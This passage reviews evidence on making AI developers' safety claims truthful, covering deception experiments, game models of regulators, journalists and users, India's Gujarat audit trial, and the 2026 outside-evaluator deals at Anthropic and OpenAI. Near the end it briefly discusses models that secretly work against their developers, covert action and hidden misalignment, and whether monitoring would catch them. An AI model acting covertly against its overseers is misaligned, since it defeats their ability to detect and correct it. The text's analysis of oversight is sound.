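The same penalty can have different effects depending on who imposes it and why. In Xiao's experiment, the third player could punish the sender before the receiver decided whether to follow the message, so punishment also served as a warning to the receiver. According to Peeters and colleagues, 19 of the 27 third players in an early version punished only false messages, so receivers had good reason to take the warning seriously.

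The effect disappeared when third players could profit from punishing. When people knew about the profit, they no longer saw punishment as a sign that the sender had done wrong, and senders deceived receivers about as often as they had without punishment. Erte Xiao and Fangfang Tan found in 2014 that punishers who could profit became more effective when they had to justify their decisions.

*Punishment*, a review of research on why people punish each other, reports that in a Liberian experiment, punishment by leaders increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee for the job, but not when they benefited from the punishments.

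This matters for proposals to let private enforcers keep all or part of a fine. Such rewards may expose more violations, but Xiao's result suggests they could also make the public doubt the findings, so a punished developer would lose less business. A rival company that accused a developer of lying would face the same doubt. A court judgment with published reasons could reduce this doubt by giving the public grounds for believing the accusation that don't depend on the accuser's motives.

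A regulator would also lose credibility if it kept the fines it collected, but a fixed budget would avoid this problem. Independent auditors usually have the opposite incentive, to keep their clients happy. In a trial in Gujarat, India, researchers tested what happens when factory auditors don't have that incentive.

Punishers may also be more effective if the people they oversee accept their authority. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, studied Ugandan farmers who already belonged to the same cooperatives (1,543 farmers in 50 cooperatives, according to F1000's *Legitimate authority?*, 2011). The farmers played a version of a public goods game, in which each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The organisers usually double the pot and share it among everyone, so the group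 does best if everybody contributes, but each player does best by keeping their own money.

In some groups, one farmer acted as a monitor with the power to punish. Grossman and Baldassarri report in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* that having such a monitor increased cooperation. Baldassarri and Grossman found that the farmers responded more to a monitor they had elected than to one chosen at random.

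The farmers were electing someone to oversee themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that elected officials, such as most state attorneys general in the United States, would be more effective than appointed ones. The closest equivalent for AI would be developers voting for their own watchdog, and they might well choose a lenient one. The farmers had a reason to choose a strict monitor, because each of them gained when the others contributed. A developer gains less from its rivals' honesty, except when one company's lie damages trust in the whole industry.

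People also seem willing to hand over the power to punish when they would rather not use it themselves. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let players in another public goods game transfer their punishing power to each other. When everyone kept their own power, punishment failed to stop people from taking advantage of the group. When they could transfer it, players who cooperated but did not punish gave their power to those who would, and the groups kept cooperating. This fits the finding from Maastricht that only a third of players regularly punished lies at their own expense. Users who object to false safety claims but won't spend time or money challenging them might do better to support a public enforcer.

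All three of these public goods and leadership experiments measured how much people cooperated, not whether they told the truth. Punishers can usually see a low contribution to a common pot, but a false statement about a safeguard may stay hidden for years. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whom people will obey than about how to detect false statements.

### From students and farmers to companies

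The most obvious difference between these experiments and the AI industry is the amount at stake. The largest gain from a lie in any of the games described here was €10, while the developer in the earlier examples stood to gain $200 million. Behnk and colleagues' results suggest that the size of the gain matters a great deal when detection is unlikely. With a 10% chance of detection, raising the gain from €1 to €10 cut honesty from about 70% to 27%. We can't safely assume that students' reluctance to lie would survive a gain millions of times larger.

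A second difference is that the students were punished for their own lies, whereas a company's fine falls mostly on its shareholders. If people are honest mainly because they dread punishment, as Behnk and colleagues suggest, a fine on the company may not deter the person deciding whether to lie. That is a reason to combine company fines with personal attestations, whose signatories would have something of their own to lose.

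Companies also make decisions in groups. *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games* (Kamei and Tabero, 2025) compared individuals with teams of three who talked before deciding. Punishment had only a modest effect on both. Players could retaliate against whoever punished them, which commonly weakens punishment in such experiments. Large developers can also retaliate, for instance by lobbying to cut a regulator's powers. The similarity between teams and individuals gives mild support for applying the other experiments to companies, although a board advised by lawyers is very different from three students who have just met.

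Those lawyers could make a company behave more like the calculating developer in the deterrence condition than any student did. The students in Spain turned down lies that would have paid on average. A compliance department can calculate that average and describe the decision to lie as a business risk. But a company with many customers has a reputation to protect, which the Spanish students did not, because they played once and anonymously. Experiments with markets in which buyers can switch sellers are a better guide to the effect of reputation.

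The experiments also made it easy to tell who had lied. A computer revealed the truth without error, so nobody punished an honest sender because of faulty evidence. Senders knew the facts, while a developer may not know whether its model is dangerous. Most of the games offered only a few fixed messages, so players could not be vague, as a company can. The experiments therefore make penalties look more effective than they would be against a skilfully worded system card.

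The findings about receivers and punishers probably apply to safety disclosures better than those about senders. Developers are organisations, but many of the people who read safety claims, sit on juries or decide whether to complain are individuals much like the participants. They may well trust a claim more because a penalty exists, decline to punish a lie when doing so would cost them money, and distrust an accuser who profits from the accusation. An authority could publish how many claims it checks each year and how many of those are false, so that the public's trust depends on how well the penalty works and not just on its existence.

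## Whether users can discipline developers without a regulator

If customers believed safety claims only when the authority checking them had a good record, the authority would have a reason to do its job well. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) explored this idea in *Trust AI Regulation?* with an evolutionary game like the one Han and colleagues used to study voluntary safety agreements. Later versions of the game add journalists, or remove the regulator and leave customers to protect themselves.

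In all these models, developers are punished for unsafe products rather than for false reports, and they never make any statement about safety. A developer would lose as much by openly selling a dangerous product as by lying about it, and would lose nothing by lying about a harmless one. The models are still useful because they show when anyone has an incentive to check on a developer, and nobody can punish a false claim without checking it.

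### Why regulators stop enforcing

Each round of the 2024 game brings together a user, a developer and a regulator, drawn at random from three populations. The user adopts the developer's AI or refuses it. The developer makes a safe product, which costs extra, or an unsafe one. The regulator pays to enforce the rules or does nothing. The regulator's funding depends on how many people adopt AI, as it would under a tax on AI sales.

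The table shows what each player earns when the user adopts. A sale of a safe product is worth 4 to each of them before costs. Safety costs the developer 0.5, and the fine for an unsafe product is 1.5. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, plus another 0.5 if it imposes a fine. The example assumes that an unsafe product slightly harms its user.

| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
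|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does nothing | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does nothing | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

A developer facing a regulator that enforces the rules earns 3.5 from a safe product and 2.5 from an unsafe one, so it chooses safety. If the regulator does nothing, the unsafe product earns more. But the regulator always does better by doing nothing, by 0.5 if the developer is safe and by 1 if it is unsafe. Regulators copy those that do nothing until none enforces the rules, and developers then stop making safe products. A larger fine makes no difference because no regulator is left to impose it. Users keep adopting an unsafe product if it is still of some use to them, and refuse it if it harms them.

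Alalawi and colleagues had in mind regulators with their own interests, such as private audit firms. The model fits those firms better than it fits state attorneys general, because attorneys general don't copy whichever colleague has the lowest costs. But public agencies also have budgets to protect, and an agency that never investigates may look as successful as one that has deterred all violations.

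### Paying regulators for results

One solution is for the government to pay regulators a bonus for each unsafe developer they catch. The bonus has to cover the cost of enforcing the rules and imposing the fine, so it must exceed 1 in this example. If enforcement cost 5 instead of 0.5, the bonus would have to exceed 5.5.

Even with a sufficient bonus, developers don't stay safe permanently. Once most of them are acting safely, regulators have few developers to catch, so enforcement loses money and regulators stop doing it. Developers then cut corners on safety until catching them becomes profitable again. Alalawi and colleagues found that this cycle can continue indefinitely.

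If users keep adopting throughout a cycle, the share of developers that are unsafe and the share of regulators that enforce both average one third. These are the shares at which regulators and developers break even. With a bonus of 2, a regulator gains 1.5 from each unsafe developer it catches, after the cost of imposing the fine. Enforcement costs 0.5, so it breaks even when one third of developers are unsafe. A developer saves 0.5 by skipping safety but is fined 1.5 if the regulator enforces, so safe and unsafe products are equally profitable when one third of regulators enforce.

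Doubling the fine to 3 would still leave a third of developers unsafe on average. It would only halve the share of regulators that enforce, because less frequent enforcement would then be enough to balance developers' incentives. Raising the regulator's net gain per catch from 1.5 to 3 would cut the unsafe share to one sixth. The earlier deterrence condition assumed a fixed chance of detection, in which case a larger fine always deters more. When detection depends on the regulator's incentives, rewarding enforcement can matter more than raising the fine.

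A bonus for every catch could also make the public doubt the regulator's findings, as profit from punishing did in Xiao's experiment.

### Users who look at the regulator's record

In the other solution, which needs no bonus, users can see each regulator's record and adopt a product only if the regulator overseeing it enforces the rules. A regulator that doesn't enforce then earns nothing, because nobody adopts, while one that does still earns 3.5 when developers are safe. Regulators gain from enforcing as long as it costs less than the 4 they receive from adoption, and developers choose safety as long as the fine exceeds the cost of safety.

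In the simulations, this conditional trust led to safe products, active regulators and widespread adoption when enforcement cost 0.5, but it failed when enforcement cost 5. At the higher cost, regulators did not enforce the rules, so cautious users stayed away. This could even leave users worse off if an unsafe product would still have been slightly useful to them. Alalawi and colleagues conclude that governments should lower the cost of enforcement by building their own expertise, and help users tell good regulators from bad ones. They suggest a register of models, so that users know which evaluation belongs to which system.

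Ordinary users probably would not be so discerning. In the Spanish experiment on lying, receivers responded to whether a penalty existed but took little notice of how well it worked. Insurers or large corporate customers might examine a regulator's record more carefully, because they have more at stake and the staff to do it.

### Journalists who watch developers, or regulators

Most people would learn about a regulator's record from someone else. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth population of journalists and commentators, who can either pay for a proper investigation or guess. Their reputation improves if they report correctly and suffers if they don't. Users can follow their advice or refuse AI altogether.

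In one version, the journalists investigate developers. If their reports are accurate, an unsafe developer sells nothing, while a safe one earns 3.5. Developers therefore choose safety whenever it costs less than the 4 they get from a sale, even though regulators stop enforcing and there is no fine.

In the other version, journalists investigate regulators, and users adopt only when the regulator is doing its job. An unsafe developer can still sell its product and pay the fine, so safety has to cost less than the fine of 1.5 for developers to choose it. Enforcement also has to cost the regulator less than 4. Reporting on developers disciplines them more strongly, because losing every customer hurts them more than the fine.

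Both versions fail if investigation costs too much. An outlet that guesses is wrong half the time in the main examples, so investigating is worthwhile only if it costs less than half the difference in reputation between a correct report and a wrong one. If a correct report gains an outlet 1 and a wrong one loses it 1, the difference is 2, so an investigation must cost less than 1. An investigation costing 5 would need a difference of more than 10.

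A journalist can count a regulator's cases and fines from public records, but usually needs a leak to learn that a developer left two failed tests out of a system card. Reporting on the regulator may therefore be cheaper, though it does less to discipline developers.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) removed the regulator from its model. Each user either always adopted the product, never adopted it, followed a free media outlet that guessed, or paid for one that was right 90% of the time. The developer earned 0.4 from a sale. The user gained 0.4 from a safe product and lost 0.8 from an unsafe one.

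If every user followed the good outlet, a safe developer would sell to 90% of them and an unsafe one to 10%. Safety would then pay if

0.9 × 0.4 − cost of safety > 0.1 × 0.4,

which means a cost below 0.32. If the outlet were right only 70% of the time, the limit would fall to 0.16. In the simulations, where only some users paid for good reporting, cooperation between users and developers broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25. It also broke down when good reporting cost each user more than about 0.35.

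Below those limits, the system tended to cycle. Once good reporting had made developers act safely, users stopped paying for it and adopted everything blindly. Developers then exploited those users, which made reporting worth paying for again. If good reporting costs 0.05, for example, paying for it beats blind adoption only while fewer than about 88% of developers are safe.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing AI. In one pair of runs, cooperation survived when half the developers were safe at the start and collapsed when only 45% were. Populations could escape this collapse in a different kind of simulation, where players occasionally tried a strategy at random. The press may therefore be better at preserving honesty in an industry that is already fairly honest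 than at reforming one in which most companies already cut corners.

The model also assumes that an unsafe product harms only its users. Readers who pay for reporting can use it to avoid a bad purchase, but they gain much less from a report on a danger to strangers.

### Users who decide how often to check

Users can also check products themselves. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) defined trust as checking less often and had users and developers interact for ten rounds. Some users always adopted the product without checking it, and some never adopted it. Others checked every round and stopped using a product once they found it unsafe.

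Two other strategies reduced checking. Trusting users checked every round until they saw three safe rounds in a row, then checked only a quarter of the time, which averages 4.75 checks in ten rounds if the developer is safe. Distrustful users gave up on a product after three unsafe rounds and then checked only occasionally whether it had improved.

Developers making safe products and all users adopting them is a stable outcome only if the expected penalty for an unsafe product exceeds the cost of safety. With a weaker penalty, the outcome depends on the cost of checking. Bashir and colleagues set the penalty at 0.1 and the cost of safety at 0.5, with a safe product again worth 4 to the user. When the cost of checking was low, developers came to make safe products. When each check cost 0.5, they alternated between safe and unsafe products. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, were then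 harmed, and finally refused to use AI.

Simulated users kept checking at a larger loss to their payoff when they learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. Developers were still mostly safe when a check lowered a user's payoff by 1, but most became unsafe when the loss was 2. Learners kept trying different strategies, so a few were always checking.

Those few users matter a great deal because an unsafe developer makes only one round of sales to a user who checks, compared with ten to a user who never does. The table shows what share of users must check to make safety the better choice for the developer at different costs and penalties, assuming that everyone else adopts without checking.

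| Cost of safety to the developer | No penalty | Expected penalty of 1 | Expected penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 37% | 0% |
| 3 | 83% | 74% | 56% |

When safety costs a developer little, a minority of careful users can protect everyone else without a regulator. When safety takes up half of the developer's revenue, more than half of the users have to check. A penalty reduces the number needed, so even a penalty too small to deter a developer by itself can help if enough users check.

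But the figures in the table also hold only if one check reveals the truth. If careful users needed five rounds to notice that a product was unsafe, the 14% in the first row would rise to 25%. If they needed nine of the ten rounds, the developer would do better with an unsafe product even if every user checked. Many safety problems take longer than that to appear, and some are never visible to an ordinary user.

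The careful minority also has to pay for its checks, while other users benefit for free. Those checks protect the other users only if everyone gets the same product. A developer that could recognise its most careful customers could give them a safer version, much as Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a benchmark.

### Language models in place of people

Researchers can't easily rerun real markets with and without a regulator, so some have used language models as the players. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave the payoffs of the 2024 game to two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In each game, three copies of the same model played the user, the developer and the regulator.

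In single-round games, the two models reacted to conditional trust in opposite ways. Users played by GPT-4o mostly refused AI when they couldn't see the regulator's reputation. When they could, trust, enforcement and safe development all became more common. With Mistral Large, users often trusted AI and developers built it safely when reputations were hidden, but showing them often led to refusal and unsafe products. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation in Mistral Large's games fell and then recovered.

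Since both models received the same payoffs, the difference must come from the models themselves. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that training data made the models more or less trusting of institutions. They compare choosing a different language model to choosing a different group of people for an experiment. With only two such groups, the results are weak evidence of how human users would behave. They may be better evidence of what would happen if companies and agencies handed these decisions to AI agents, although today's models might well choose differently.

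Balabanova and colleagues ran a similar test of their game that includes journalists, with language models playing the roles. The models playing journalists investigated when accurate reporting brought a large enough reward, as the theory predicts. The models playing regulators seldom enforced the rules. When the journalists watched regulators instead of developers, the developers cut corners more often than the theory predicts.

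*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the October 2026 simulation of a market with a regulator, is far more detailed. Six developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 months. Benchmark scores influence which product customers choose, but their satisfaction depends on the product's actual capabilities. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading developer's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later.

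Fixed rules determine how the simulated customers react to an incident, so the speed of their reaction is an assumption. The regulator also has to escalate through a series of measures with compulsory gaps between them. This run is therefore not evidence that customers punish faster than regulators. A simulation like this can show what follows from a set of assumptions, and sometimes the result is surprising enough to be worth testing on real data.

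The main experiment shows how a score can mislead buyers even if the developer reports it truthfully. Keeping a benchmark's questions secret is supposed to stop developers from training for the test. In the simulation, secrecy narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on ten of thirteen benchmarks but widened it on three. One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning meant to reward medical knowledge. General reasoning counted for more in the secret version, and developers were already strong at that, so their scores rose although their products were no more useful to medical customers.

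The paper proposes using the same simulation to test compulsory disclosure, and audits with penalties for broken promises, but it has not yet done so.

### What buyers do with honest information

User pressure also depends on whether buyers use good information when they have it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI*, using an online experiment with 330 people. They based it on what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell bad products from good ones.

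Participants made 30 judgments about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. For each one, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and "lemons" 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons. Participants earned about ten cents for each correct answer.

Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw a true but incomplete accuracy label. Every good system had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the lemons, whose poor training data made them fail in real use. The last group saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the data, which together identified every lemon.

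The table shows how often an AI system would be right if the participant picked at random from the systems that looked good. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

| Lemons among the ten systems | No information | Accuracy label | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 90% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 90% |
| 9 | 15%–23% | 34% | 90% |

In the bottom row, 23% is the average over all ten systems and 15% is the figure for the nine lemons. The researchers tested full information only in that market.

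The accuracy label helped a great deal when lemons were not too common. When six of the ten systems were lemons, the AI systems were a worse choice than the participant's own judgment without the label, but a better one with it. Erlei and colleagues found that this improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Participants used the label to avoid bad systems, but it did not change how often they used AI. The label helped much less when nine of the ten systems were lemons.

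Nobody in this experiment could lie, so it shows the most buyers could gain from a perfectly enforced ban on false claims. Even then, a third of the lemons kept their high scores because the scores were true. Removing those lemons would also require a duty to disclose the data problems.

Even participants with full information, who could see which system was right 90% of the time, handed over only about 58% of their decisions and earned roughly 20% less than if they had always used that system. An honest developer with an excellent product may therefore gain fewer customers from honesty than it would in the models. Participants also learned after every judgment whether it was correct, but people who rely on a safeguard against biological weapons get no such feedback.

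### Liability against reputation

Experiments on credence goods come closer to that situation. Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, studied 936 participants who played buyers and sellers. Only the seller knew whether the buyer needed a cheap service or an expensive one. Sellers could provide less than the buyer needed, provide more, or charge for a service they had not provided.

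The experiment tested several remedies. In some versions, liability rules prevented sellers from providing too little. In others, buyers could recognise sellers they had met before, or choose between competing sellers. Liability made the market work much better, while reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it did not make the market more efficient without liability.

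This is some of the best evidence from human subjects against relying on customers alone, because sellers had a reputation to lose and that barely helped. Buyers could even tell afterwards when a service had failed to solve their problem, which most users of an AI safeguard can't do. But liability in the experiment was automatic and never failed, while a real court or regulator has to find and prove a breach. The experiment therefore shows the value of perfect enforcement, not of the enforcement a government could provide. The buyers also had no press, expert reviewers or large customers to warn them.

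### Which claims users can police

Users are most likely to discipline a developer without a regulator when they can check a claim easily, notice quickly that it is false, and bear the harm themselves. A claim that a coding model rarely breaks working software meets all three conditions. Programmers find out within days whether it is true, lose time if it is false, and can warn others. If 14% of them check and the rest get the same product, the developer may have no reason to cut corners.

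Business customers are well placed to be that minority. A bank can spread the cost of testing a model over thousands of employees, and a developer would notice losing the account. But a bank tests for problems that would hurt it. It has little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help someone make a virus, and its lawyers would probably not allow the test.

Claims about catastrophic risks fail all three conditions, because outsiders can rarely check them and most of the possible victims are not customers. In terms of the models, checking is not worthwhile for any one user, so almost none check. The developer will then choose safety only if the expected penalty exceeds what safety costs, and boycotts and lawsuits are unlikely to impose a penalty that large before a disaster.

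A public enforcer could punish false reports and leave users to punish unsafe products, so it might not have to judge whether products are safe. In the model with no regulator, raising the accuracy of reporting from 70% to 90% doubled the highest cost of safety that developers would accept, from 0.16 to 0.32. Journalists and reviewers rely heavily on what developers disclose, so a law that made those disclosures more truthful could have a similar effect. It would help most with risks that buyers care about and least with dangers to other people, because accurate information about those dangers does not by itself give customers a reason to leave.

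The regulator needs outside pressure too. In the 2024 model, regulators with no reward for enforcing the rules stopped enforcing them, however large the fine. If the regulator published its record of checks, journalists and large customers could judge its work on everyone's behalf, with far less effort than they would need to check a developer's safeguards.

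## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the checker

Customers and officials who can't check a safety claim themselves depend on someone who can. The company making the claim usually chooses and pays that checker, which gives the checker a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this distorts audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who hired and paid factory auditors and then measured the factories' pollution themselves.

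### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and report to both the plant and the regulator.

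Under the old system's safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported readings they had never taken. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

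The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others got four changes:

- *Assigned auditors.* The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random from certified firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common fund, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
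- *Re-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system. Auditors there did not expect the re-checks, and the results did not affect anyone's pay. The researchers could therefore compare what auditors reported with what the plants actually released in both groups.

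Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings (73%) were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The four changes cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particle readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks.

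Several firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when working under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come only from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

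The way the regulator punished plants probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its inspectors found a plant emitting more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the plant was less than 50% over. Accurate audits gave a plant reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to punish what they revealed. An honest audit of an AI developer would have the same weakness if it could lead to at most a $1 million fine.

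Better auditors also did little to get more plants to file audits. Around 30% of plants in each group filed none in a typical year, although the penalty could be closure. The survey data suggest that, under the old system, plants that were especially dirty tended not to file.

### Which of the changes worked

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed to the result. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would have failed alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor would have looked for a lenient one, even if a central fund paid the fee. Re-checks would have had less effect if a reputation for leniency still brought auditors work. Without re-checks, auditors could have taken higher pay without doing better audits.

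Two weaker pieces of evidence suggest that re-checks and accuracy pay helped make audits more accurate. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The timing suggests that the pay had an effect, although something else might have changed then too. Auditors who had recently had a surprise re-check at one plant under the old system also became more accurate at other plants under that system.

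The experiment shows that changing who chooses and pays auditors works when someone also checks the auditors, but not whether that change would be enough on its own.

Credit ratings provide a better test of whether payment alone matters. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Agencies once sold ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they started charging the companies that issued the bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the gap between those dates in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012).

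While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bonds higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. The payment method was not assigned at random, and a higher rating is not necessarily false. But using Moody's as a benchmark makes it unlikely that a change in the economy caused the rise.

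Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Together with the 1970s evidence, this suggests that being paid by the company under review can distort the judgments of even large agencies with reputations to protect.

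### Paying auditors to stay vigilant

The evolutionary game in the previous section showed that a regulator paid for each violation it catches stops looking once violations become rare. In *Both Eyes Open*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2023) examined a related problem for private regulators of AI. They warn that companies will learn how hard each regulator looks and behave accordingly, so a careful regulator would find nothing and earn no bounty.

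"Both Eyes Open: Vigilant Incentives Help Regulatory Markets Improve AI Safety" recommends a "vigilant incentive", under which the government pays a regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million more than a careless one, and a developer lies only to careless auditors. If the government pays auditors $5 million for each lie they catch, neither auditor earns anything, because the careful one is told no lies and the careless one misses them. The careful auditor ends up $1 million worse off. If the government instead pays a fixed $5 million fee but withholds it from an auditor found to have missed a lie, the careful auditor keeps $4 million after its extra costs. The careless one keeps $5 million unless the lie is discovered. The careful auditor therefore earns more on average whenever a missed lie has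 more than a 20% chance of being discovered.

This incentive only works if someone finds the lies that auditors miss. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did this, and auditors earned the same for an accurate report whether the plant was clean or dirty. Repeating a pollution reading takes a day, but deciding whether an auditor should have noticed an AI model's hidden ability could be as hard as the original audit. Claims about what the test logs contain would be easier to re-check. The incentive would also weaken if developers became honest with every auditor, because careless auditors would then have no lies to miss.

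### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside the company. Each developer chose its own evaluators. The table compares the main terms of these arrangements with those of the Gujarat trial.

| | Gujarat trial | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker? | Researchers, at random | Anthropic | OpenAI |
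| Who pays? | A central fund | METR's donors | METR takes no fee; OpenAI supplies tools and computing |
| What can the company redact or delay? | Nothing; the regulator gets the full report | Narrow categories of information, but not publication itself | Confidential information, including evidence; it can also request delays |
| Who can end the access? | Not the plant | Anthropic | OpenAI, by not renewing short engagements |

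Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. METR can publish its findings on risks and incidents without permission. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

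Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards together. Accenture is large enough not to depend on that deal, but it has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with Anthropic.

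METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The evidence from credit ratings therefore applies to METR only indirectly. But an evaluator that needs access to do its work might still soften a report to keep that access.

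Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose or dismiss them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has no authority Anthropic can't revoke, and quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic published terms that gave up its veto, but under those terms Anthropic still chooses the evaluator and the social ties remain.

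OpenAI's terms are tighter. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo looks for models that secretly work against their developers, Transluce examines the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

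The engagements are short and narrow. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, a narrower task than it had proposed. The post also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Their work would therefore not settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

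UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI can also redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can then explain how the redactions limit what readers can judge.

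The rules on talking to staff may matter more. OpenAI selects which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An engineer who knows that a system card is false would find it hard to tell an assessor without the company learning of it.

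Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said these terms made it easy to hide things. OpenAI had apparently fired them over how they shared information in an outside safety project, so they have a grievance, but they also know from the inside how such projects work. OpenAI told NPR (in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio) that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

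### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic offer an early test of whether a checker chosen by the developer will criticise it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Among other things, it claimed that the models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm.

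Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

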